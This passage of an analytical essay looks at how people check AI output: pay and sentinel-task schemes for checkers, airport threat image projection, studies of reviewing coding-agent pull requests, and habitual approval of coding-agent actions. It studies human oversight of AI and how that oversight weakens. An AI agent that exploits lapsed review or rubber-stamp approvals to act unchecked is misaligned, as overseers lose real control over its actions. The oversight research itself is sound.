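In every row, a careful worker earns only 25 cents more per output than one who reads nothing. The rest of the pay is for what the AI got right. Yin and colleagues prove that whenever pay rises in a straight line with accuracy, and workers don't mind risk, average pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/q. Verifying only a random tenth of the outputs doesn't reduce the bill, because the pay for each verified output then has to be ten times as high.

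Fines would be far cheaper. At an error rate of 1 percent, a $50 fine for each missed error would also make the worker catch half the errors. The fines would average 25 cents per output, so a wage of 37.5 cents per output would cover the fines and the effort. But one missed error would cost the worker their wages for 133 outputs. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, the fine would have to be $500, or the wages for 1,333 outputs. The paradox therefore depends on workers being unable or unwilling to risk losses that large.

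### Why a firm might prefer a worse AI

Bastani and Cachon find that a firm in this position may limit its use of AI, rely on the AI alone and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. The example shows how the last option can make sense. Suppose each uncaught error does $1,000 of damage, and the employer pays for correct work whenever that is cheaper than leaving errors in.

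| AI error rate (q) | Cheapest choice for the employer | Average cost per output |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Pay enough for the worker to catch every error | $10 |
| 5% | Pay enough for the worker to catch every error | $20 |
| 3% | Leave everything unchecked | $30 |
| 1% | Leave everything unchecked | $10 |
| 0.1% | Leave everything unchecked | $1 |

An employer who replaced the AI that errs in 10 percent of outputs with the one that errs in 3 percent would triple its costs. The employer would do better to wait for an AI that errs in fewer than 1 percent. Catching every error takes only 50 cents' worth of effort, so an employer who could see how much effort checkers put in would pay for full checking in every row.

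An employer can pay much less for checking when the AI's errors are predictable. Suppose an AI errs in 1 percent of outputs, but all its errors fall in a recognisable tenth of them, such as contracts in a foreign language. The error rate within that tenth is 10 percent, so the employer can pay $5 for each correct output there and nothing elsewhere. The worker still catches half the errors, but average pay falls from $49.75 to 48 cents per output. Cachon makes a related point in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, where he describes knowing when to let AI take a task as a separate skill from reviewing or correcting its work.

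Other economists have reached similar conclusions with different arguments. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, Colliard and Zhao (2025) find that better AI can raise what investment firms have to pay their workers, because an investment is more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans show that an employer who wants effort from a person is more likely to let that person make the decision and to invest less in the AI's reliability.

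### Can a cleverer pay rule help?

Pay doesn't have to rise in a straight line with accuracy. An employer could instead offer a bonus for exceptional accuracy, or pay workers for agreeing with one another. Yin and colleagues prove that under any rule that rewards accuracy alone, the pay needed still grows without limit as AI errors become rarer, though it may grow much more slowly than under a straight-line rule. In the example, their proof implies that the minimum pay per output rises by 58 cents each time the error rate falls tenfold.

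However, the proof assumes that a single rule has to sustain effort at every error rate. An employer who knows the current rate can change the rule as the AI improves. Suppose q is 1 percent and the employer pays about $82 for each batch of 100 outputs that contains no errors. The worker's best choice is again to catch half the errors, but average pay is about 50 cents per output instead of $50. Batches of 1,000 would have much the same effect at an error rate of 0.1 percent.

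This saves a lot of pay, but to know whether a batch is free of errors, the employer has to check every output in it, which is the job it hired the worker to do. A worker who catches half the errors would also earn nothing for 39 percent of batches.

### Planting errors

Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant errors in a small, random share of tasks, called sentinel tasks. Because the employer knows where these errors are, it can pay a bonus for each one the worker corrects. Workers know how common sentinel tasks are and how large the bonus is, but not which tasks are sentinels.

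Suppose 5 percent of tasks are sentinels and the bonus is $10. Each unit of effort raises the worker's expected pay per task by 0.05 × $10, or 50 cents, so the worker chooses an effort of 0.5. The worker then earns the bonus on half the sentinels, which averages 25 cents per task. Neither the effort nor the average bonus depends on how often the AI errs.

The worker now catches half of the AI's real errors whatever the error rate q, so the escaped-error rate falls in proportion to q. For Lijo's worker, who bore all the damage and chose how long to read, the escaped-error rate stayed the same as q fell, until the worker stopped checking.

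Sentinels make checking cheaper, but not always worthwhile. The bonuses come to about $5 per real error caught when q is 10 percent, $53 when q is 1 percent and $526 when q is 0.1 percent. If an error does $200 of damage, an employer with the most accurate of these AIs should still leave its work unchecked. The employer also has to pay for making the sentinels.

An employer could reduce that expense by using fewer sentinels with larger bonuses. In the formula, a $500 bonus on one task in 1,000 works as well as a $10 bonus on one in 20. But workers who dislike risk would value the rare bonus less, and some might go weeks without seeing a sentinel and stop believing there are any.

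Yin and colleagues tested their method in simulations of data labelling, where people correct an AI's labels and a researcher uses the results to estimate a statistic. Combined with a way of choosing which items to send to people, sentinels cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 80 percent on survey data and 70 percent on protein data. The method still beat the alternatives when the simulated workers responded to bonuses only 25 to 75 percent as strongly as the employer expected. Because the study was simulated, the savings depend on real workers responding to bonuses roughly as the model assumes.

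### How sentinel tasks can fail

Sentinels lose their effect if workers can recognise them, because workers' effort on an output depends on how likely they think it is to be a sentinel. If workers can partly tell the difference, and put that chance at 4 percent instead of 5 for a real output, they catch 40 percent of real errors instead of 50 percent. If they can always tell, they have no reason to check real outputs. The employer may not notice, because such workers could earn perfect scores by correcting every sentinel while missing every real error.

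The employer can make sentinels by altering the AI's output or by reusing errors that people caught in its past output. Past errors are harder to recognise as sentinels because they are genuine, but they include only the kinds of error that people have caught, so a high score on them may be poor evidence of a checker's ability to catch the kinds that everybody misses. They also become scarce as the AI improves. If it errs in 0.1 percent of outputs and people catch half of those errors, it takes a million outputs to collect the 500 sentinels needed for 10,000 tasks.

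Altered outputs are easier to produce, but they may teach workers to look for the wrong things. If 5 percent of outputs are sentinels and the AI's error rate is 0.1 percent, about 98 percent of the errors a worker receives are planted. If the employer mostly changes dates and the AI mostly misreads contract clauses, workers will get better at checking dates. Yin and colleagues argue that the difference between planted and real errors matters less in work such as proofreading, where most of the effort goes into careful reading and the correction is easy. Numerical estimates are harder to alter well, because a careful worker may accept a small change as a reasonable answer, while a large one is obvious without checking.

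The employer also has to keep planted errors out of the finished work. A worker who catches half of them leaves a planted error in 2.5 percent of tasks. With the same AI, the worker misses a real error in only about 0.05 percent of tasks. Forgetting to remove one in 50 of the missed planted errors would therefore roughly double the number of errors that reach the client.

### Fake weapons in real luggage

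Airports have long used a version of this method to test luggage screeners. Threat image projection, or TIP, adds a pre-recorded image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle to Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

In the system Hofer and Schwaninger describe, screeners who don't respond to a fake threat within a set time get a message that they missed it. They also get a message when they find one, or when they raise an alarm and there was no fake threat. Because the machine reveals each test straight away, a missed one doesn't stay in circulation. An employer could do the same with AI output by revealing each sentinel as soon as the worker submits it and restoring the correct version.

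Airports use TIP to test whether screeners are paying attention. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, they also use it to make targets less rare, since people tend to miss rare ones, and to give screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never receive. A laboratory simulation of video surveillance, reported in FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013), provides some evidence for the effect of frequency. Participants missed about 45 percent of threats when only two appeared in two hours, and fewer when threats appeared more often. Planted errors might therefore improve checking even without a bonus, so better detection under TIP would not show that Yin and colleagues' bonuses work.

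Even this well-established system has had problems with realism, and an unrealistic image, such as a gun that appears to float outside a suitcase, tests very little. For the same study, screeners rated a representative sample of TIP images and found visible artefacts in 24 percent and unrealistic scenarios in 26 percent.

Scores for individual screeners are also unreliable unless they cover many images, so Hofer and Schwaninger recommend aggregating the data. The same would apply to AI checkers. A worker who catches half of all sentinels would usually score between 40 and 60 percent on a set of 100, and if 5 percent of tasks are sentinels, the worker must check 2,000 tasks to see that many. An employer can pay a bonus for each sentinel caught without waiting that long, but should not dismiss somebody over a few misses.

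Someone also has to collect the results. The US government's audit office (GAO, 2016) found that some airports had failed to send their TIP results to the national database in every year it examined. It blamed incompatible software and the lack of automatic uploads. The missing data limited what the Transportation Security Administration, which runs the screening, could learn from its own tests. GAO later recorded that the agency had acted on its recommendation to fix this.

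### Do people check less when the AI is better?

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested this on 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview, based only on the applicants' likely maths ability. The applications described real people who had taken an international skills test, so Dell'Acqua could score every decision. He paid the recruiters their usual hourly rate, which averaged about $40, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

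He randomly assigned each recruiter to work with no AI, an AI that was right about 75 percent of the time, one that was right about 85 percent of the time, or one that always reported the right answer. He told recruiters how accurate their AI was and let them practise with it. The table shows the results for the last 32 applications, adjusted for differences between recruiters.

| AI | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiters | Time per application |
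|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| Weaker | 75% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| Better | 85% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Perfect | 100% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the better AI followed its advice more often and spent less time on each application than those with the weaker AI. Dell'Acqua concluded that firms may get more accurate decisions from a worse AI because people stay alert. The evidence for this is thin. The one-point gap in accuracy between the two groups could easily be due to chance. The gap was larger on a ten-point scale that also accounted for recruiters' confidence, but it only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

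Collins's main objection in *Human-AI collaboration* (2024) is that the better AI would have been right 85 percent of the time if the recruiters had left it alone. Their interventions lowered accuracy to 74 percent, so for every 100 applications they overturned about 11 more correct recommendations than wrong ones. On this task, an employer would do best to use the better AI without the recruiters. Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the difference in time. He adds that Dell'Acqua described the two AIs in different words as well as different numbers, so the wording may have caused some of the effect.

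The time recruiters spent doesn't fit the idea of falling asleep very well either. Those with the better AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI at all, while the weaker AI made people take ten seconds longer. The extra time gained them little, since they would have been right about as often if they had approved every recommendation.

The experiment therefore supports the claim that people look harder at the work of an AI they know to be less accurate. It doesn't show that this improves the final decisions. It also doesn't show that higher pay would have made recruiters with the better AI more careful, because everyone had the same bonus scheme.

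### Jobs that make care worthwhile

If careful work becomes too expensive, a firm may stop asking for it. In *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) model an employer who can offer a well-paid job that requires care or a badly paid one that requires little. They assume that AI makes acceptable work much easier to produce but careful work only slightly easier.

Suppose a careful worker always produces a good result, worth $400 to the firm, while a careless one does so 75 percent of the time. Careful work takes $40 worth of effort and careless work takes $20. The firm has to pay $80 for a good result to make care worthwhile, which leaves the worker $40 better off and the firm with a profit of $320. Now suppose AI reduces the effort to $35 for careful work and $5 for careless work. Being careless now saves the worker $30 of effort instead of $20, so the firm would have to pay $120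 for a good result to get careful work. It earns more by paying a flat $5 and accepting careless work. Its profit falls to $295, and the worker's gain falls to zero if they have no better job to go to. Both are then worse off, even though AI made the work easier. Fahn and colleagues show that workers may adopt AI on their own even when this is the outcome.

Employers can also redesign the job so that people have a reason to pay attention. Athey suggests in Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* that it may be worth leaving people in charge even when an AI would decide better, because having authority motivates them. This argument is theoretical, and giving people authority could also lead to worse decisions. In Collins's reading of the recruiter experiment, recruiters had the final say and made the better AI's recommendations worse.

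Professional norms may sustain some effort without extra pay, depending on what the norm values. Suppose a worker in the earlier example feels as bad about missing an error as about losing $10. Like a $10 fine, this leads them to catch all errors when q is 10 percent, but only a tenth of them at 1 percent and a hundredth at 0.1 percent. A worker who takes pride in reading carefully, whether or not there is anything to find, has the same motive at every error rate. Training that stresses the harm from missed errors may therefore become less effective as AI improves, while a habit of checking every source might not.

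Knowledge at Wharton states that professional norms alone are not enough when AI rarely fails. The recruiters with the perfect AI are a partial counterexample. Dell'Acqua told them the AI was right more than 99 percent of the time, yet they spent nearly as long on each application as recruiters without AI and opened about as much of it. They overruled the AI about 15 percent of the time and were wrong whenever they did. Something other than the expected bonus kept them working, perhaps habit, pride or concern for their reputation with clients. But the job lasted about an hour, which is too short to show whether they would keep up that effort after months of finding no errors.

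Airport screening suggests that even motivated people need shorter spells of checking when the work is intense. CASRA (2018), a Swiss aviation security research centre, describes a study that used TIP results to track screeners at checkpoints and found that their performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high.

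## What does code review show?

A pull request is a proposal, made by a person or an AI coding agent, to change a shared program. It shows which lines of code would change. Other developers can review the request by reading the code, commenting on particular lines, and approving it or asking for changes. Someone with permission then merges the change into the program or rejects it. GitHub, a website where many projects keep their code, records these steps publicly, so researchers can follow how people check AI's work on real projects for months at a time.

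Careful review takes the reviewer's time, while most of the benefit goes to other people. If a reviewer catches a bug, users avoid a fault and other developers don't have to track it down later. Open-source projects, whose code anyone may use, may have thousands of users, few of whom know who did the review. The reviewer's own share of the damage, D, is therefore small, and the models predict too little checking. But the models leave out some of what reviewers gain. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) notes that review spreads knowledge of the code and helps newcomers learn, so it can be worth doing even when it finds no errors.

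### How thorough was review before AI agents?

In 1976, Michael Fagan of IBM published a method for formal code inspections. Most teams now use a lighter process, in which reviewers read changes online when they have time. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical modern review as a short discussion between a few people that ends in a quick approval.

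Human review of code was already incomplete when AI agents arrived. Agarwal and colleagues collected pull requests made since 2020 in 2,860 GitHub projects, and found no notable trend in review before agents became common in 2025. Since then, people have merged about 14 percent of human-written pull requests without any human review, and that share has barely changed.

### Do reviewers become less careful?

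In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents, and who wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. About half of the reviewers became more approving, while 28 percent became less so. The rise in approvals was larger between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews.

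| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approved the request | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviewer asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The median time before an agent's request was reviewed also rose, from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 hours in the later one. That time includes any spent in a queue, so the increase doesn't mean that people read for longer. Yu and colleagues suspect that reviewers had growing backlogs. That would fit Kuhle's model, in which more output makes each reader's attention scarcer.

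Yu and colleagues conclude that reviewers probably got into the habit of approving. Another explanation is that the agents improved, so reviewers were right to trust them more. Developers updated all four main agents in the study during 2025.

### Habit or earned trust?

Reviewers did not become more lenient in general. In the same projects, the approval rate for human-written requests fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June, while the rate for agents' requests rose from 30.7 percent in January to 41.7 percent in July. But the same pattern would appear if agents' work improved and people's did not. The typical size of an agent's request stayed about the same, which suggests that later requests weren't simply easier, though size is a poor measure of quality.

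A better test separates the effect of reviewers' experience from that of the date. If agents improved for everyone, approvals should rise with the date, even among people who have reviewed few requests. Yu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each reviewer and found that approvals rose with experience and hardly at all with the date. This is only weak evidence for habit, because each person's experience increases with the date, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, too few to separate the two effects reliably. Experienced reviewers may also have learned to give agents clearer instructions and more suitable tasks, which would improve the code they received.

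Yu and colleagues rely most on the drop in comments. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust agents would approve more requests but inspect them just as closely. But Lijo's worker was right to spend less time on each draft as the AI improved. Better code also gives even a careful reviewer less to comment on. The drop is therefore consistent with both explanations.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, makes the reviewers look less careless. It examined about 10,000 of their comments. Reviewers wrote fewer comments over time, but the comments did not become more perfunctory. The average length was 17.6 words in the first tenth of reviews and 17.5 in the last, and comments stayed about as technical and about as likely to ask for something specific. The paper also describes the rise in approvals as small.

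The number of bugs that get past reviewers would be more informative. Suppose 20 percent of agents' requests contain a bug and reviewers catch half of them, so 10 percent of all requests get through with a bug. If agents improve until only 15 percent of requests contain a bug, reviewers can catch just a third of them without letting more through. If agents don't improve, the same decline in care lets 13.3 percent through. Approvals rise in both cases, so they can't show which has happened. In both papers, the researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of how good the agents' code was.

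Developers' accounts suggest why reviews might get shallower even if agents did not improve. Agarwal and colleagues used AI to sort through 3,100 articles and online discussions about code review, then built a theory from the results. Many developers wrote that they skim because agents produce more code than they can read. Others found that polished code makes them less careful, or that reviews take longer because nobody can explain why the agent wrote the code that way. Some read every line because they expected the agent to be erratic. Agarwal and colleagues present these explanations as hypotheses, since people who write about their work online may not be typical.

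### More agent requests get a review

People are reviewing more of the code that agents write, though perhaps more lightly. Agarwal and colleagues found that among projects with agent requests, the share that merged all of them without human review fell from 34 percent in May 2025 to 13 percent in February 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of all merged agent requests that had no human review fell from more than half to about 12 percent, slightly below the rate for human-written requests. The median time to merge an agent's request rose from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours.

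Both this result and that of Yu and colleagues can be true, although Agarwal and colleagues see them as opposites. Yu and colleagues measured what people did once they had decided to review a request, using data that end in July 2025. Agarwal and colleagues measured whether anyone reviewed a request at all, mostly after that date. For example, if a project goes from reviewing half of its requests to reviewing 88 percent, and reviewers go from catching 60 percent of the bugs in those requests to catching 40 percent, the share of all bugs caught still rises from 30 to 35 percent.

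### Does this fit the threshold rule?

The threshold rule is to check only when qD exceeds k. Projects that sometimes skip review seem to choose which changes to skip. Agarwal and colleagues found that nobody reviewed 69 percent of agents' changes to tests, which are programs that check other code. The unreviewed share was 41 percent for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, and 25 percent for bug fixes. This fits the rule if a mistake in a test usually does less damage than one in a bug fix. Tests may also take less time to check, because a developer can run them.

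The same pattern doesn't appear in human-written requests, where the share without review ranged only from 8 percent for new features to 14 percent for changes to the systems that automatically build and test code. A bad test does the same damage whoever wrote it, so damage alone can't explain why people skip reviewing so many more of the agents' tests. People may review colleagues' work partly to learn from it or to help the author, or because project rules require it.

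The trend over time is harder to reconcile with the rule. If agents improved between May 2025 and February 2026, checking should have become less worthwhile, yet it became more common. The rule could still hold if projects found that agents made more mistakes than expected, gave them riskier work, or started checking it faster, for example with AI reviewing tools. Projects that adopted agents later may also have been more cautious from the start. Agarwal and colleagues did not measure error rates, damage or checking time, so their data can't show which explanation is right.

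### Who counts as a reviewer?

Published estimates of how much agent code goes unreviewed range from about 2 to 79 percent. Much of the gap depends on whether researchers count the person who gave the agent its task as a reviewer.

In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of pull request in the same projects. They counted merged requests with no comment or review from any person other than the submitter. These made up 20 percent of requests that people wrote without AI, 79 percent of those that people submitted after working with an agent, and 2 percent of those that agents submitted from their own accounts.

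It seems unlikely that involving a person made other people so much less careful. Part of the explanation may be whose account submits the request. A developer who assigns a task to an agent counts as an outside reviewer if the agent submits the code from its own account, but not if the developer submits the same code from a personal account. Gao and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people use agents for easy changes that need little discussion. They did not test either explanation.

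Agarwal and colleagues ran into the same problem. In the average project, the submitter was the only person involved in reviewing 40 percent of agent requests, compared with 22 percent of human-written ones. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's if the person who assigned the task counts as an independent reviewer, but much less if that person counts as the author.

Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, found a similar gap in who makes the final decision. Among merged pull requests, the submitter merged 77.5 percent of the agent ones and 57.6 percent of the human ones.

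How much review a study finds also depends on which projects it includes. Duma and colleagues found no recorded review for 61 percent of 33,596 agent requests. But in projects where they could compare agents' requests with people's, humans took part in reviewing 30.1 percent of the agents' requests and 30.8 percent of the people's. About 26 percent of human comments on agents' requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with under 2 percent on human-written requests. Duma and colleagues also counted approvals without comments as no review, so some of the code they counted as unreviewed may have been read carefully.

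| Study | What counts as unreviewed | Agent requests | Human requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues, all projects | No recorded comments | 61% | – |
| Duma and colleagues, projects with both kinds | No comments from a human | 70% | 69% |
| Gao and colleagues, merged requests | Nobody but the submitter took part | 2% from agents' accounts, 79% from people's | 20% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, merged in February 2026 | No human review, even by the submitter | 12% | 14% |
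| Agarwal and colleagues, average project over the whole period | Nobody but the submitter took part | 75% | 52% |

The last two rows suggest that people look at most agent code before merging it, but that the reviewer is often the developer who assigned the task. That developer knows what the code should do and may be held responsible for it, which is a reason to check. But a developer who misunderstood the problem may give the agent the wrong instructions and then approve code that follows them, while a colleague would be more likely to notice the mistake.

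### Approving what agents do

Coding agents also run commands, open files and connect to other services. A command can delete data, and opening a file can expose a password. Neither has to leave a trace in the finished code, so many agents ask the user to approve such actions first. Each approval takes a moment, but an agent may ask many times in an hour.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half reported carefully reviewing most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of the careful reviewers, 61 percent often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67 percent of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sixty-nine percent of all respondents agreed that reading code line by line could not keep up with what agents produce.

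Some of the answers fit the threshold rule. Developers were least likely to skip close review for requests to read passwords and other sensitive files, which 21 percent often approved without it, compared with 36 percent for requests to connect to the internet or other services. But developers of safety-critical systems, where mistakes can cause physical harm, approved six of the seven kinds of action without close review more often than other developers did. And 70 percent of people who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of people who knew of none. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions.

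In the survey, developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to look less closely when the agent asked for approval, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. However, respondents described their own habits, and the researchers did not seek a representative sample.

Anthropic's data on its coding agent, Claude Code, show that people supervise it differently as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent work without approving its actions in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them do so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9 percent of the agent's steps compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that new users check each step in advance, so they rarely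 need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

Letting Claude Code act without approving each step could save effort, since most steps need no correction. It works less well for actions that can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file. The number of interruptions doesn't show how many mistakes users missed. Anthropic's own account, which The Greek Courier reposted as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), adds that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so part of the shift away from step-by-step approval may come from users discovering a setting they would have preferred all along.

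Anthropic later made a more independent mode the default for many customers. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests and suggests that approving can become a habit. But if 97 percent of the actions were safe, a user who read every request carefully would approve the same share. Anthropic also used the figure to argue for its new default. A better test would plant a few harmful requests, as Yin and colleagues propose, and count how many users approve them.

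### Do more defects escape?

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) provide the most direct evidence on defects that escape review by checking whether somebody had to repair a merged request within 30 days. They looked for later bug fixes that changed at least one of the same files, then used an AI model to judge whether each fix repaired a problem the earlier request had caused. When a researcher checked a sample, 90 percent of the repairs the model had identified were genuine.

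In the first half of 2025, 3.68 percent of 2,012 merged agent requests needed such a repair, compared with 2.34 percent of 4,063 human-written ones. Within the same projects, the odds of a repair were 62 percent higher for agents' requests, although the uncertainty range is 10 to 139 percent.

A repair is only a rough sign of an escaped defect. The count leaves out defects that nobody noticed or that took more than a month to fix. If people read agents' code less closely, they may also notice fewer of its defects. But about 70 percent of the repairs to agents' requests came from the same agent that made the request. If asking an agent for a repair takes little effort, its users may fix small flaws that other developers would leave alone, which would make agents look worse.

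*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) found no such disadvantage. It compared 2,275 merged agent requests with the same number of human ones in Python projects. The agents' requests were about as likely to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The study covered only one language and a longer period, and it used a different measure of defects. Any of these could explain the disagreement, so it is unclear whether agents' merged code has more defects than people's.

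Code that passes review can still have problems. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) used an automated tool to examine 1,210 merged pull requests in which agents had tried to fix bugs. The tool found new problems in the changed code. Most were signs of poor design. Bugs were less common but often severe. Some agents seemed to introduce more problems than others, mostly because they made larger changes.

It is also hard to tell how many defects review prevents. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agent requests that later needed repairs had received slightly less review than the others. But within a single project, requests with ten times as much review activity had 2.4 times the odds of needing a repair. The likely reason is that people discuss difficult changes more, and difficult changes go wrong more often. Measuring the effect of review would require comparing similar requests that received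 different amounts of it, ideally assigned at random.

These studies lack the most important evidence. They don't show whether more defects escaped as reviewers approved more requests, or whether fewer escaped as more projects began to review agents' code. They also don't show how many errors the code contained before review, so nobody can calculate what share reviewers catch. Yu, Liu and Zhang note that defect rates after merging would be the cleanest test of whether reviewers have become careless, but their dataset doesn't include those rates. Researchers could collect this evidence by tracking repairs to the requests each reviewer approved, from their first review to their latest. They would need recent data, because the records of approvals and repairs end in mid-2025 and coding agents have become far more capable since then.

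## What does radiology show?

Studies of code review seldom show how many errors got past the reviewers. Breast cancer screening comes closer, because many of the cancers that radiologists miss come to light within a few years. Screening programmes count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal result and before the next screening is due. Not all of these are mistakes. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the mammograms (breast X-rays) behind 119 interval cancers in Switzerland. They could see signs of cancer in only 37 cases (31 percent).

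Screening also resembles checking a reliable AI, because almost everything the reader sees is normal. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. Many countries already pay for double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram and may discuss it if they disagree. Germany's programme requires this, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, although radiologists are scarce and each reads hundreds of mostly normal images a week. Even with two readers, German screening found about 70 percent of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

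### Why do people miss rare targets?

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for target objects in simulated luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when one in 100 did.

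Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) later tested radiologists during their normal work, in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the caseload of 14 radiologists at a US hospital, so cancer stayed rare, at about 1 percent of cases. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 planted cancers, or 30 percent. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12 percent. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six readers in the laboratory, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

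The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the frequency of cancer, and interruptions or a backlog may have caused some of the misses in the clinic. Lack of motivation is a less likely cause because, as Evans and colleagues point out, the radiologists believed the clinic cases were real patients and knew the laboratory session was a study.

Missing a larger share of cancers doesn't necessarily mean missing more cancers. The laboratory readers missed six per 100 mammograms and the clinic readers only 0.3, because the clinic had so few to miss. When targets are extremely rare, though, the higher miss rate may offset the smaller number of targets. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from an airport-screening game. Players spotted 92 percent of illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent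 of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. If those detection rates applied at exactly 1 percent and 0.1 percent, players would miss about 0.8 and 0.7 items per 1,000 bags, so making the items ten times as rare would hardly change the number missed.

### Wanting more evidence and giving up early

People want more evidence before they report a rare target, which is one cause of the effect. This is partly sensible. A faint spot might be 20 times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. If half of the women have cancer, a woman with the spot has a 95 percent chance of having it, but if one in 100 has cancer, her chance is 17 percent. A reader should therefore be slower to call the spot cancer in the second case. In screening, though, a missed cancer does so much more damage than a needless follow-up that a 17 percent chance is still worth investigating.

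*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report seeing one, but their ability to tell targets from other things hardly changed. The researchers found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. The true effect may be smaller than their average, because small studies tended to report larger shifts. Few studies tested targets rarer than 1 percent.

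The other cause is that people stop looking too soon. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking research in which radiologists never looked at the area around the cancer in more than a third of their misses. Some misses in the laboratory may just be hasty answers. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) argues that people get used to answering "no" quickly, and that they make far fewer errors if they can correct an answer.

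Both causes may have contributed to the results of the mammography study. The radiologists wrongly flagged 27 percent of the healthy cases in the laboratory and 20 percent in the clinic. Under the standard statistical model of such decisions, requiring enough extra evidence to produce that drop would have raised the share of missed cancers from 12 percent to about 17 percent. They missed 30 percent in the clinic, which suggests that they also searched less thoroughly. But the study had only 50 healthy cases, so the difference could be due to chance.

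### Would a bonus help?

A bonus for each cancer found would give radiologists a reason to report more of the doubtful cases. They would find more cancers, but they would also recall more healthy women, because the bonus doesn't help them tell who has cancer. It might also make them search for longer. Caruso and colleagues list reward among the factors that can influence the low-prevalence effect, so a bonus may help.

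But more direct attempts to make people search thoroughly have mostly failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including showing people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at, making them wait before answering, and presenting half of the items at a time. None of these removed the effect. Filming people while they searched improved detection overall, but they still missed rare targets more often than common ones. Someone who wants to find every error, and would gain by doing so, may therefore still miss a larger share of them as they become rare. Lijo's worker, by contrast, checks less because checking is no longer worth the time.

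Making targets more common works better. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007, and according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one helped people find more rare targets. It used short bursts in which targets were common and people were told after each answer whether they were right. It also led to more false alarms.

Becker and colleagues found that scattering known targets through the work helped as much as a burst of them. Their participants were students who searched for particular letters among similar ones. In an eye-tracking experiment, the students found 76 percent of the real targets when the researchers added known ones and 68 percent when they didn't. Most of the gain came from looking in the right place more often.

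However, when students had to look for two kinds of target and all the additions were of one kind, they got no better at finding the other. Sentinel tasks that don't resemble an AI's real errors may likewise fail to help checkers find those errors. The additions also made up between a sixth and a quarter of everything the students saw, which would be a heavy burden on a working checker. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases increased detection no more than adding a second reader did.

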